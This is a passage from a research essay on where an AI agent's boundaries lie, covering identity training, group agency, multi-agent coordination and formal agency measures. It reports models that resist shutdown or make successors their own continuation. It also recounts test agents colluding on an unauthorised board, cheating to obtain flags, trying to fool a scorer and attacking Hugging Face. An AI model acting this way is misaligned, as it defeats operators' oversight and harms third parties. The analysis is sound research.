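| Its running process | +52 | 0% | 24% |
| Its model family | +27 | 39% | 42% |
| Its goal | +8 | 80% | 43% |
| Its preferences | +24 | 83% | 45% |

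The training didn't make the models more protective in general, because refusals to end the other four things mostly fell. The models' decisions also depended on whether the thing they identified with could survive elsewhere. Versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of proposals to shut them down when an identical deployment would take over their work, but only 18% when the replacement was unrelated. When asked in another scenario how to train a more capable successor, models without the training made it follow the operator 96% of the time, while versions that identified with a family, a goal or preferences made it their own continuation in 43% to 48% of responses.

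These results come from multiple-choice answers, with one training run per version, and no model had tools to act with. One untrained model, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision in only 9 of its 64 responses about replacing its parameters, so its baseline is unreliable. Hao and Ho attribute the effects to the logical structure of each self-conception. But the dialogues included statements about when "you end", and people in human writing often don't want to end. The models may have applied that attitude to whatever they had learned to call "I".

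The untrained models didn't have a consistent boundary either. They almost never accepted an identical deployment as themselves, which suggests that "I" referred to the running process. Yet they approved 47% of proposals to replace that process with an identical deployment, compared with 11% for the versions trained to identify with the running process.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked inside models for a narrower boundary, between a model's own messages and everyone else's. They placed the same text in a conversation under the assistant, user or system label and compared the activations in 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the activations were distinct when the text carried the assistant label. Seven of these 13 could also identify the text as their own, and no model without the distinct activations could do so. One of the seven,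 Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for text under the assistant label and at most 0.07 for other text.

They then edited the activations. Replacing a few components of the mark with those of a user's message removed the recognition in all seven configurations they tested, which covered six models. The reverse edit made the models identify a user's message as their own, though sometimes only weakly. The mark also affected behaviour in a guessing game. In the game, a message announces that its writer has chosen the secret number, and the model should wait for a guess if the message is its own or make a guess if it is the user's. In the configurations that could play the game properly, at least one of the two edits shifted the model's role in the predicted direction.

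This boundary encloses a conversational role, which is closer to the character than to the weights. It also depends on the scaffold, since the mark follows the label whether or not the model wrote the text. Names may work similarly. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji report in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) that models more convinced by the false claim that they were Claude showed a stronger preference for Claude.

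These results give internal perspectivalism mixed support. A model's account of its own boundary can measurably change its choices. But Hao and Ho installed five incompatible accounts with only 150 training updates each, without any corresponding change in how the models were built. So anyone who uses a product's self-description to decide where its boundary lies is in effect letting the developer decide.

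### Whether the whole is redundant

If part and whole are both agents, it can seem that only one of them can cause a given act. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, events in its nerves and muscles are enough to cause the movement. The mouse is a different thing from those events, and an action doesn't normally have two separate sufficient causes, though a death can if two gunmen fire at once. So the mouse apparently didn't cause the movement. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the best-known argument of this form, about whether mental states can cause anything if brain states already do.

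In *Agency*, Wallace describes a related problem for the standard theory of action, on which an action is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. On this theory, the agent must have no causal role beyond that of those states. Wallace says this is unbelievable from a common-sense view because the agent seems to have disappeared.

A pluralist can reply that the mouse acts *through* its nerves, so the two are not like two gunmen. Levy (2018) makes this point about people in *Agency is realized by subpersonal mechanisms too*. The philosopher John Doris had argued that we lose our agency when processes we wouldn't endorse cause our behaviour. Levy answers that the mechanisms Doris describes help us respond to reasons, and so make up our agency. The same relation between part and whole also answers Kim's argument, though that was not Levy's target.

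The whole can also explain something that the part leaves out. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet tile. The scarlet colour was sufficient, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, so "because it was red" is the better explanation. Similarly, suppose any of a hundred patterns of nerve activity would have taken a mouse to some cheese. Blocking the one that occurred would make little difference if another took its place, whereas feeding the mouse first would keep it where it was. An experimenter explaining why the mouse went to the cheese should therefore cite its hunger, while a vet explaining why it limped on the way should look at its nerves.

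Explanations at both levels can therefore be true, but their contributions shouldn't be added together. If a language model and the product that contains it both deleted a file, there was still only one deletion.

### Whether agents become too common

Pluralism may count so many systems as agents that the word stops being informative. One response is to measure agency by degree. Desmond and Huneman (2022) propose that measures of information integration capture agency more straightforwardly than consciousness. A pluralist could use these measures without integrated information theory's rule against overlapping boundaries, so that a cell and the animal it belongs to could both be agents, to different degrees.

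Degrees of agency separate strong cases from trivial ones only if the measure is good. On maximum entropy goal-directedness, a thermostat that makes one correct choice between two settings scores $\log 2 \approx 0.7$, and a mouse that makes twenty correct choices among four directions scores $20\log 4 \approx 27.7$, which is a sensible ranking. But if the mouse is grouped with a thermostat in another country, and the proposed utility rewards both the cheese and the right temperature, the pair scores 28.4, so this arbitrary combination looks more agentic than the mouse.

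An integration measure would give a score of zero to a pair of parts that don't affect each other. It might still give a high score to two mice fighting over a piece of cheese, since each constantly affects what the other does. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that realist accounts of AI agency should require some unity of purpose. This requirement would exclude the fighting mice, along with many of the systems that would count as agents if having a Markov blanket were enough.

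Unity of purpose is a matter of degree. People have conflicting desires, and the departments of a firm often work against each other, so a pluralist has to decide how much conflict one agent can contain. Even with a reasonable threshold, "agent" would cover a very wide range of things. Pluralists can accept this, as we accept that "animal" covers both sponges and chimpanzees, but they can't infer much about a system from the word alone. They also have to specify what kind of agent it is and how strongly it qualifies.

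## Whether the formal definitions agree about one AI system

The server-repair system is small enough to work through completely. One of two commands, "restart" or "rollback", fixes the fault, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If the first command fails, the assistant tries the other. The model chooses this second command in version A, and a fixed rule in the scaffold runs it in version B. Three of the definitions are precise enough to apply here: the causal experiment, maximum entropy goal-directedness and the Markov blanket. None of the papers behind them discusses this system, so the conclusions are inferences from the definitions, not published results.

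### The causal experiment

The causal experiment changes how commands affect the server and tests whether the system's policy changes in response. Suppose that after a server update, the first command still works half the time, but when it fails, repeating it now succeeds and switching to the other command doesn't. The assistant repaired every server before the update, but if it keeps switching after an error, it will now repair only half.

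The first causal model includes every attempt, with variables for the first command, the error message, the second command and whether the server ends up working. In version A, the weights turn an error message into the other command, and they will still do so after the update because ordinary use doesn't change them. In version B, the weights determine only the first command, and the update changes neither how they do that nor the scaffold's rule. By this test, neither the weights nor the model plus scaffold is an agent in either version, which matches what Kenton and colleagues say about frozen policies in reinforcement learning.

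The verdict assumes that the prompt doesn't mention the update. Adding "if a command fails, run it again" to the prompt might change what the model does in version A, but it wouldn't affect the retry in version B, where the model isn't called after a failure. Similarly, retraining on updated servers could teach version A's model to repeat the command, but it couldn't change version B's retry rule, which is outside the weights. It could at most improve the first guess of version B's model, and only if one command started to work more often than the other.

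The boundary can also be drawn to include the operators. If an operator notices that half the servers stay broken and replaces the switching rule with "run the same command again", by rewriting the prompt in version A or a line of code in version B, the wider system adapts, because it has changed its policy in response to its actions having different effects. To count as an agent, it must also pass the test for a terminal arrow, which requires the adaptation to stop once the second command no longer affects the outcome. The wider system passes if the operator edits rules only when another rule would work better, but fails if the operator edits them whenever servers are down, even when no command could help.

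It is less clear that widening the boundary makes the whole system the agent, because the agent it brings inside may just be the operator. If the modeller adds the operator's edit as a separate variable and holds it fixed, the retry rule no longer responds to the update, and only the edit does. The experiment then labels the edit as the decision and the second command as a chance event, much as it labels the blueprint and not the thermometer when both are in the model.

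### Recording only the last command

Model plus scaffold gets a different verdict if the modeller records less. Suppose the only variables are the last command that the system runs and whether the server ends up working. The experimenter fixes which commands work, watches many repairs, and then changes the setting:

| Commands that repair the server | Last command the system runs |
|---|---|
| Only restart | Restart |
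| Only rollback | Rollback |
| Either one | Whichever it tried first |
| Neither | Whichever it tried second |

The first two rows show adaptation because, in both versions, the last command changes when the working command changes from restart to rollback. The system is the same as before, but the modeller has left out the failed first attempt, so a response to an error message now looks like a change of policy, as in the repeated choice that Kenton and colleagues describe.

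The last two rows test whether the arrow is terminal, since in both of them the choice of command makes no difference to the server. If the model starts with restart with probability $r$, the last command is restart with probability

$$r \text{ when either command works}, \qquad 1-r \text{ when neither does}.$$

These are equal only if $r = \tfrac12$. A model that is equally likely to start with either command therefore passes, and model plus scaffold counts as an agent. A model that always starts with restart fails, because its last command changes from restart to rollback when the server goes from accepting anything to accepting nothing, though it has no reason to prefer either command in either situation. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents never switch without a reason, so their theorem doesn't cover such a system, and their algorithm finds no decision in it. It is odd for agency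 to depend on this, since a model with a fixed first choice repairs exactly as many servers as one that chooses randomly.

The same shortcut can make the weights count as an agent. In version A, the last command the model requests is the last command the system runs, so the table also applies to the weights. In version B, the model makes one request and receives no result, so its last request is the same whichever command works.

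### Goal-directedness toward a repaired server

Maximum entropy goal-directedness compares predictions that assume a goal against random guessing. Here, the utility is 1 if the server ends up working and 0 if it doesn't. We first treat the model plus scaffold as the system and count every attempt.

The first command is a pure guess. Someone who assumes that the system wants a working server still has no idea which command it will try, and predicts each with probability one half. The retry is different, because only the other command can work, so the same assumption predicts the retry with certainty. A retry happens in half of all repairs. Measured in bits, the score is

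$$\left(\log_2 \tfrac12 - \log_2 \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac12\right) = 0 + \tfrac12 = 0.5.$$

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give a value of about 0.35. This value is the same in both versions because the boundary encloses both the model and the retry rule.

Two decisions with two options each could give a score of up to 2 bits, but an assistant that repairs every server gets only a quarter of that. It gets no credit for the first guess, or for anything it might do once the server is working. In 20 repairs there will be about ten retries. Each correct retry doubles the odds that the system is pursuing a repair rather than choosing at random, so ten multiply the odds by about 1,000. But the rule "always run the other command" predicts those retries equally well, so the score can't distinguish a system pursuing a working server from one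 that just switches commands.

The weights alone score 0.5 bit in version A, where the model makes both choices, and zero in version B. In version B the model makes only the first choice, and the scaffold completes the repair whichever command the model picked. Every policy the model could follow leads to the same outcome, so assuming it has a goal doesn't help predict its choice. Giving extra utility for a quick repair wouldn't raise the score, because both commands are equally likely to work the first time. The half bit in version B comes from the retry rule, and with a boundary around the scaffold alone, that one line of code would score the full 0.5.

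If the boundary includes the operators, the score depends on which of their decisions we count. If an operator has to approve each repair before it starts, and always does, her approval is a third decision that the goal predicts perfectly, and the total rises to 1.5 bits. If she refuses half the requests to save money, the score toward a working server falls, although she may be pursuing her own goal effectively. Measuring how well she pursues it would require a utility function that includes cost.

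Variables matter here too. Suppose we count only the last command, and include the fault that determines which command works. The last command always matches the fault, so the score doubles to 1 bit. The system now looks as if it knew the fault in advance, because the model leaves out the failure that revealed it. Listing more options also raises the score. If doing nothing counts as a third option at each step, an observer who assumes the goal can rule it out both times, and the score with every attempt included rises from 0.5 to

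$$\log_2\tfrac32 + \tfrac12\log_2 3 \approx 1.38 \text{ bits},$$

even though the system behaves exactly as before. MacDermott and colleagues warn about this sensitivity.

The score stays at 0.5 bit after the update that made the switching rule fail, even though every retry is now the worst possible choice, because the measure doesn't distinguish reliable failure from reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that makes the score negative when a system does worse than chance. Random commands repair three quarters of the servers both before and after the update, while the switching rule repairs all of them before and half of them after, so the signed score falls from +0.5 to −0.5. Recalculating the signed score under changed conditions would detect the failure to adapt that the causal experiment tests for, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar extension as future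 work.

### Blankets around everything

A Markov blanket exists at each of these boundaries. During a call to the model, the inside is the values the network computes, and the blanket is the prompt and the reply. Anyone who knows the weights, the prompt and the reply learns nothing more about those values by inspecting the server. For model plus scaffold, the blanket is the full record of commands sent and error messages received. For the widest system, it also includes whatever the operators read and do. But people have so many other contacts with the world that a real blanket there would not fully separate the inside from the outside.

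Software that nobody would call an agent has a blanket too. The retry rule in version B receives a signal that a command failed and sends another command, and those two signals screen it off from everything else. Even works that use blankets to study agency, such as the LessWrong post *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* and *A Matter of Time* (2026), deny that a blanket is enough to make a system an agent.

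One could look at what crosses the blanket instead of whether it exists. A commenter on *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, another LessWrong post, argues that the statistics of a blanket define an object, not the blanket alone. On this proposal, versions A and B are the same kind of object at the wider boundary, because they send the same commands after the same errors. They differ at the boundary of the weights, because only one model receives error messages. This is a useful way to compare systems, but it doesn't establish which statistics belong to agents.

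Companies usually run many copies of a model at once, and this complicates the narrow boundary. Suppose two copies are repairing two unrelated servers. An observer can see every prompt and reply, but doesn't know which of two equally likely sets of weights the company installed, and both sets would have given the same replies so far. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights in the two copies, with values 0 or 1, and let $b$ be all the prompts and replies. Because the copies always share their weights,

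$$p(\theta_1 = 1, \theta_2 = 1 \mid b) = \tfrac12, \qquad p(\theta_1 = 1 \mid b)\,p(\theta_2 = 1 \mid b) = \tfrac14.$$

The internal states of the two copies share 1 bit of information that their inputs and outputs don't account for. Inspecting one copy would reveal what is in the other, so one copy's prompts and replies don't form a Markov blanket around it.

If the observer already knows the weights, the correlation disappears and each copy has its own blanket again. Otherwise, one can add the weights to the blanket, which puts most of the model into its own boundary, or draw a single boundary around all the copies. In the extreme case, described in a footnote in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, the observer knows the value of every variable. No variable then gives further information about any other, so any set of variables is a blanket. The number of blankets around a company's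 models therefore depends partly on what the observer treats as uncertain. This fits the view of Bruineberg and colleagues that blankets belong to models of a system.

### The verdicts together

The table summarizes these results. The column for the last command assumes that the model is equally likely to choose each option for its first command. The scores count every attempt, each with two options.

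| Boundary | Version | Causal test, every attempt | Causal test, last command only | Score toward a working server | Has a blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A | Not an agent | Agent | 0.5 bit | Yes, if the weights are known |
| Weights | B | Not an agent | Not an agent | 0 | Yes, if the weights are known |
| Model and scaffold | A | Not an agent | Agent | 0.5 bit | Yes, if the weights are known |
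| Model and scaffold | B | Not an agent | Agent | 0.5 bit | Yes, if the weights are known |
| Model, scaffold and operators | A and B | Agent, if an operator sees the failures and edits the rule | Agent | Depends on which decisions and goals count | Roughly |

The definitions don't agree. Some verdicts in the table differ because they are about different systems, some because they are based on different variables, and some because they reflect different concepts of agency.

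#### Different systems

In version B, the weights score zero and the model plus scaffold scores 0.5 bit. These scores don't conflict because they describe different systems. Two people who disagree about whether "the AI" is pursuing a repair may both be right, if the one who says it isn't means the model alone and the other means the model plus scaffold.

Experiments can settle disputes of this sort once each side says which system it means. Both versions send the server the same commands, so the experiment has to replace a part rather than just observe the server. Suppose an engineer replaces each of the model's choices with a coin toss. Version A now picks its retry at random, and its success rate falls from 100% to 75%. Version B still repairs every server, because the scaffold's rule picks the retry. This result rules out the claim that version B's model was responsible for its perfect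 record. It doesn't show that the part that made the difference should be called "the agent".

#### Different variables

The model plus scaffold fails the causal test when the modeller includes every attempt, but can pass when the modeller counts only the last command. The boundary, the definition and the behaviour are the same in both cases. This illustrates Abel and colleagues' claim about causal variables, at least when the first choice is even. It supports their claim better than comparing the weights with the product does, because both verdicts concern the same system.

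How the variables are labelled can matter as much as which variables the model includes. In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without marking some variables as mechanisms, and that the causal test finds an agent only in the marked version. Suppose a modeller draws the working command, the last command and the outcome as three ordinary variables. The last command still depends on which command works, but the test now treats this as an ordinary dependence rather than a change of policy, so it finds no agent. The goal-directedness score is 1 bit either way, which MacDermott and colleagues count as an advantage of their measure, though the score still depends on which variables the model includes.

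Experiments can resolve part of this disagreement by showing that a short list of variables leaves out something important. Suppose someone forges an error message after restart has already worked. Both versions will then run rollback, so the last command will be the wrong one. A model that includes every attempt predicts this result correctly, but a model with only the last command and the outcome can't represent the forgery. This gives an engineer worried about false alarms a good reason to include the error message. It gives no such reason to someone who only wants to know whether the product finds the working command on a normal day.

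#### Different concepts of agency

The three definitions give different results even when applied to the same version of the assistant (version A), with the same boundary (model plus scaffold) and every attempt included. The system fails the causal test for agency, but its goal-directedness score is above zero and it has a Markov blanket. All three definitions are compatible with the facts that the assistant switches after an error, repairs every server, and would keep switching after the update. They differ on whether agency consists in adapting to new consequences, being predictable from a goal, or having a boundary that separates inside from outside.

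Miehling and colleagues' definition of functional agency can lead to another verdict because it also requires a system to represent how actions lead to outcomes. Version B's retry rule does not represent this, since it would send the same command whether or not that command ever worked. Version A's model might represent the fact that a failed command is unlikely to work again, or it might have learned only a habit of switching. Examining the network's activations could help determine which. Under this definition, the two versions could therefore differ at the wider boundary even though they behave identically.

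No experiment on the server can show which concept is right, because the accounts make no conflicting predictions about it, but experiments can show what each verdict is useful for. The goal-directedness score helps to predict the next retry while conditions stay the same. The negative verdict from the causal test is a correct warning that repairs will fall by half after the update. That warning matters more than the half-bit goal-directedness score to an engineer deciding whether to leave the assistant unattended. The existence of a blanket predicts neither the retry nor the fall in repairs, but it identifies which signals the engineer would need to record.

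## Whether a whole system can have goals that its parts lack

Version B of the server-repair assistant repairs every server, although its model only guesses once and its retry rule would send the same command whether or not it worked. It is tempting to say that the assistant as a whole has a goal its parts lack. People say similar things about firms, committees and groups of AI agents, but they may mean any of three claims:

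- *A new goal*: the whole pursues something that no part pursues.
- *A lost goal*: a part pursues something that the whole doesn't. In the actor-critic learner, for instance, the critic aims at accurate estimates while the pair pursues reward.
- *An amplified goal*: one part already has the goal, and the others help it succeed. A crowbar lets a burglar open more doors without adding any aim of its own.

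The difference matters for safety testing because testing every part separately could reveal a part's goal that the whole amplifies, but would miss a goal that only the whole has.

### Consistent members and an inconsistent group

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known argument that a group can have attitudes of its own, most fully in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On their account, an agent represents the world, has motivations and acts on both, and organised groups such as courts and companies can do this. They argue that a group's opinion is more than whatever most of its members think, because majority voting can leave a group with contradictory opinions even when every member is consistent.

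In a version of their example, three engineers agree to install a software update if and only if it has passed its tests, fixes a real problem and is easy to undo.

| | Passed its tests | Fixes a real problem | Easy to undo | Install it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts all three conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a different way of counting votes can't solve the problem if the procedure must accept any consistent set of individual views, give all members equal influence, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. For connected questions like these, any such procedure will sometimes produce inconsistent or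 incomplete judgements.

To stay consistent, a group therefore cannot always follow the majority of its members on every question. The engineers could vote on the three conditions and let the conclusion follow, but they would then install an update that all of them would have refused. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes without having to match them on each question. Anyone who knew the votes and the procedure could still work out the result.

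The example shows that a group can make a decision that no member supports, but it doesn't show a group with a new goal. The group and all three engineers want to install exactly those updates that meet the conditions. A new goal could still develop over time if the group treats its past decisions as binding and makes later plans fit them. The group could then end up working towards something that none of its members would have chosen.

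List extended the comparison to AI in a 2021 article, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that companies and AI systems raise similar moral and legal questions because both can be goal-directed agents without being human. He suggested that some AI systems might, under certain conditions, qualify as responsible agents with limited legal personhood, as corporations do. The voting argument also applies to how engineers build AI systems. If Ana, Ben and Chloe were three calls to a language model, and the scaffold counted their votes on each condition, the product would install an update that every call would reject. Asking the model whether to install the update would give the wrong prediction, because the decision depends on the scaffold's counting rule as much as on the model's weights.

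### When every member gains

While List and Pettit ask how a group can be consistent, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member of a group would be better off as part of it. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and treat the more probable outcomes as the ones the agent favours. They define the utility of outcome $o$ to agent $i$ as $\log P_i(o)$ because developers train language models to maximise log probability.

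To form a group, they multiply the members' probabilities, each raised to a weight $\beta_i$, and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The weights sum to 1, and $Z$ does the rescaling. This is *logarithmic pooling*, and it amounts to averaging the members' utilities. Many neural networks do the same arithmetic when they add up scores from several components before converting them to probabilities. A member gains from joining if the group's behaviour gives it a higher expected utility than its own behaviour did:

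$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i] > \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i].$$

Suppose two friends choose between three places to spend a Saturday. The numbers below follow a construction from the paper.

| | Park | Museum | Cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Second friend alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Both, pooled with equal weights | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The park's pooled weight is 0.899, and the museum's is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.001} = 0.01$, as is the cinema's. Dividing each by their total, 0.919, gives the last row. The first friend's expected utility alone is

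$$0.899\ln 0.899 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.001\ln 0.001 \approx -0.333,$$

and in the group it is

$$0.978\ln 0.899 + 0.011\ln 0.1 + 0.011\ln 0.001 \approx -0.204.$$

The second friend gains by the same amount. Each of them nearly vetoes the other's second choice, which leaves the place they both like.

The result depends on how the friends combine their preferences. If they tossed a coin to decide who chooses, the museum and the cinema would each have about a 5% chance of being chosen, and each friend's expected utility would fall to −0.561. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities in this way cannot make one member better off without making another worse off.

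Logarithmic pooling has the same limitation if there are only two outcomes, because the group's probability for either one always lies between the members' probabilities. If one friend chooses the park 60% of the time and the other 90%, the group chooses it between 60% and 90% of the time. The first friend gains because the group goes to the park more often than she would alone, and the second loses because it goes less often. If they favour different places, both lose, because the group chooses each friend's favourite less often than that friend would alone.

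Everyone can gain when there are three or more outcomes, but some sets of agents are so incompatible that no choice of weights achieves this. Even when a member gains, some of its own parts may not. If the first friend combines a tired self and an energetic one, she may benefit from the group while one of those selves does worse, which gives a precise meaning to the idea of a lost goal.

The theory is less informative about new goals. In the example, the group's favourite place is the one both members already preferred. Each friend could also have beaten the group's score by going to the park every week on her own, which would have scored −0.106. The group helps them only by acting less randomly than they do.

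With different numbers, the group's favourite can be an option that neither friend likes best. Suppose the first friend chooses the museum 54% of the time, the park 45% and the cinema 1%, while the second chooses the cinema 54% of the time, the park 45% and the museum 1%. The pooled pair goes to the park about 75% of the time. But this is an ordinary compromise, and it leaves both friends worse off by the paper's measure, at −1.24 instead of −0.74.

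A more serious problem is that almost everything has members under this theory. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their sense can be divided into any number of distinct agents that pool to produce it. For example, a fair coin is the pool of one agent that favours heads 90% of the time and another that favours tails 90% of the time. It is also the pool of two agents that favour heads and tails, respectively, 99% of the time, but we wouldn't normally say that a coin contains two agents with opposing goals.

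The best-known application of Lee and colleagues' theory is to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make the opposite character easier to elicit. They show that strengthening a helpful component, while keeping the model's overall behaviour nearly fixed, can force the weight on an opposed component to rise. But they accept that the components in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona inside a trained model. The result is therefore a warning about goals hidden inside a well-behaved model only if the model actually contains such components.

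### Agency from the interaction of simple parts

Miehling and colleagues argue that a system can have a high degree of functional agency even when none of its parts does. A language model alone may confuse correlation with causation, but with tools it can run an experiment, store the result and correct its next prediction. Several agents that tell one another how confident they are might catch mistakes that each would miss alone, as groups of people sometimes do. In these cases, the whole system gets better at predicting the results of its actions, or at adapting when those results change. This doesn't give it a new goal, because functional agency concerns how a system chooses the means to an objective that someone has already set.

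The discussion of delegation by Miehling and colleagues is closer to this question. When one agent gives part of its task to another, the second agent's goal comes from inside the system. Miehling and colleagues say the pair therefore has some autonomy over its goals, while each agent alone can only choose how to reach the goal it has. The longer the chain of delegation, the less the user's original request constrains the goals at the end of it.

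Suppose a user asks a product made up of several agents to reduce storage costs. One agent tells a second to remove unused files, the second decides that "unused" means unopened for a year, and a third deletes the company's old tax records. Although nobody asked for this, it is not yet evidence that the whole system had the goal of deleting tax records. We would also want to know whether the system would try again if the first attempt failed, or go on to delete the backups. The third agent, however, does have the goal of deleting files that nobody has opened for a year. Delegation therefore explains how a system's parts acquire new goals better than it explains how the whole system does.

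Miehling and colleagues support their position with findings from psychology, neuroscience and biology. They don't measure the effects in AI systems, and they say the effects won't appear automatically. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about measuring goals but make a related proposal. They question the assumption that goals inside individuals cause goal-directed behaviour, and would instead study how such behaviour arises in simulations of many interacting agents.

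### Coordination in a guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether groups of language models are more than collections of individuals. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

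The game is hard for agents that all think alike. If the target is 104 and all ten make the same guess, the total can move between 100 and 110 but never reach 104, so some agents have to guess differently from others. In preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

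The analysis looks for *synergy*, which is information that several variables provide together but not separately. Suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is on. The position of one switch reveals nothing about the lamp, whereas the positions of both reveal everything. For the groups, Riedl compares how well the whole predicts its own future with how well its members do:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

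$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess (adjusted for the target), and $I$ is mutual information, or how much one variable reveals about another. A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of all the agents' guesses do.

The evidence for synergy is statistically strong only when the groups are combined. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a result significant at the 0.05 level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Riedl's conclusion therefore rests on a combined test, which can detect a slight tendency shared by many groups. If chance alone were at work, the probability of a combined result at least as extreme as Riedl's would be below $10^{-16}$. Typical scores, after corrections for bias, were also above zero with all three prompts.

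The prompts made more difference to the kind of coordination. Agents with personas settled into distinct roles more often than those with the plain prompt, and agents also told to think about others did so even more often. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. The third agent's guesses added little information beyond those of the best pair, so the agents were mostly adjusting to the same group feedback rather than forming complicated alliances.

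Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor the overlap in agents' information predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl also repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 and showed similar signs of coordination, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop its guesses swinging back and forth.

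*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues from these results that anyone who claims a group of agents is greater than the sum of its parts should support the claim with a similar test. This is reasonable, but a group could pass such a test without having a goal of its own. The prompt had already given every agent the goal of matching the hidden number. Riedl adds that synergy also occurs in very simple systems, such as models of contagion, and should not be taken as a sign of sophisticated thought.

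### One model in two scaffolds

The scaffold greatly affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, where the player must work out both the rules and the aim. In September 2026, the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize, published results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

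| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With both scaffolds at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. From low effort upwards, more reasoning helped a lot in the Standard scaffold but hardly at all in the other, perhaps because Astra no longer had to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

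OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations allowed it to solve all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

These comparisons show that capability depends on the boundary, but not that Astra has different goals in the two scaffolds. It could in principle, because a player that loses track of earlier moves might also mistake the aim of the game and pursue a different one. But a mistaken aim and a failed plan would both lower the scores, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

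### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case of collective behaviour occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

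The test had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and noticed that a shared store of software packages contained traces of other agents. One agent began leaving messages there. Within hours, the agents using this message board had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag that way, so they put much of their work into fooling it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find records showing how the scorer operated.

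The board was organised, though not perfectly. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that originated with it. Agents adopted conventions for claiming and vetoing work but still sometimes came into conflict. METR concludes that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

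One could describe all this as the work of one agent spread over many machines, many cooperating agents, or one policy running in many copies.

Some agents volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to break into, to test whether a modified version would load in its place, even though failure would almost certainly cost them their own task. This seems to favour the view that the system is a single agent whose parts serve the whole. But the agents who recruited volunteers looked for those with little budget left. They also told agents that had already seen a flag, and so expected disqualification, that they had no score to lose. An agent in that position gives up very little by helping, so the behaviour is also compatible with separate agents that care mainly about their own results and somewhat about others.

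There could be a simpler explanation for why over 90% of the 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack quickly joined it. If most ran on the same weights and read similar messages, their participation may reflect one disposition repeated hundreds of times rather than hundreds of independent decisions. But the agents ran on several models, mainly an internal OpenAI one, and had different tasks, memories and roles. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, according to a case quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

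On the present evidence, the collective mainly amplified a goal that its members already had. Agents with impossible tasks were trying to cheat before they found the board, and it gave them more ways to cheat. The plan to attack Hugging Face was new, but its purpose was still to get a passing score. This conclusion is tentative because METR's investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and had so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

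### Which goal survives a swap

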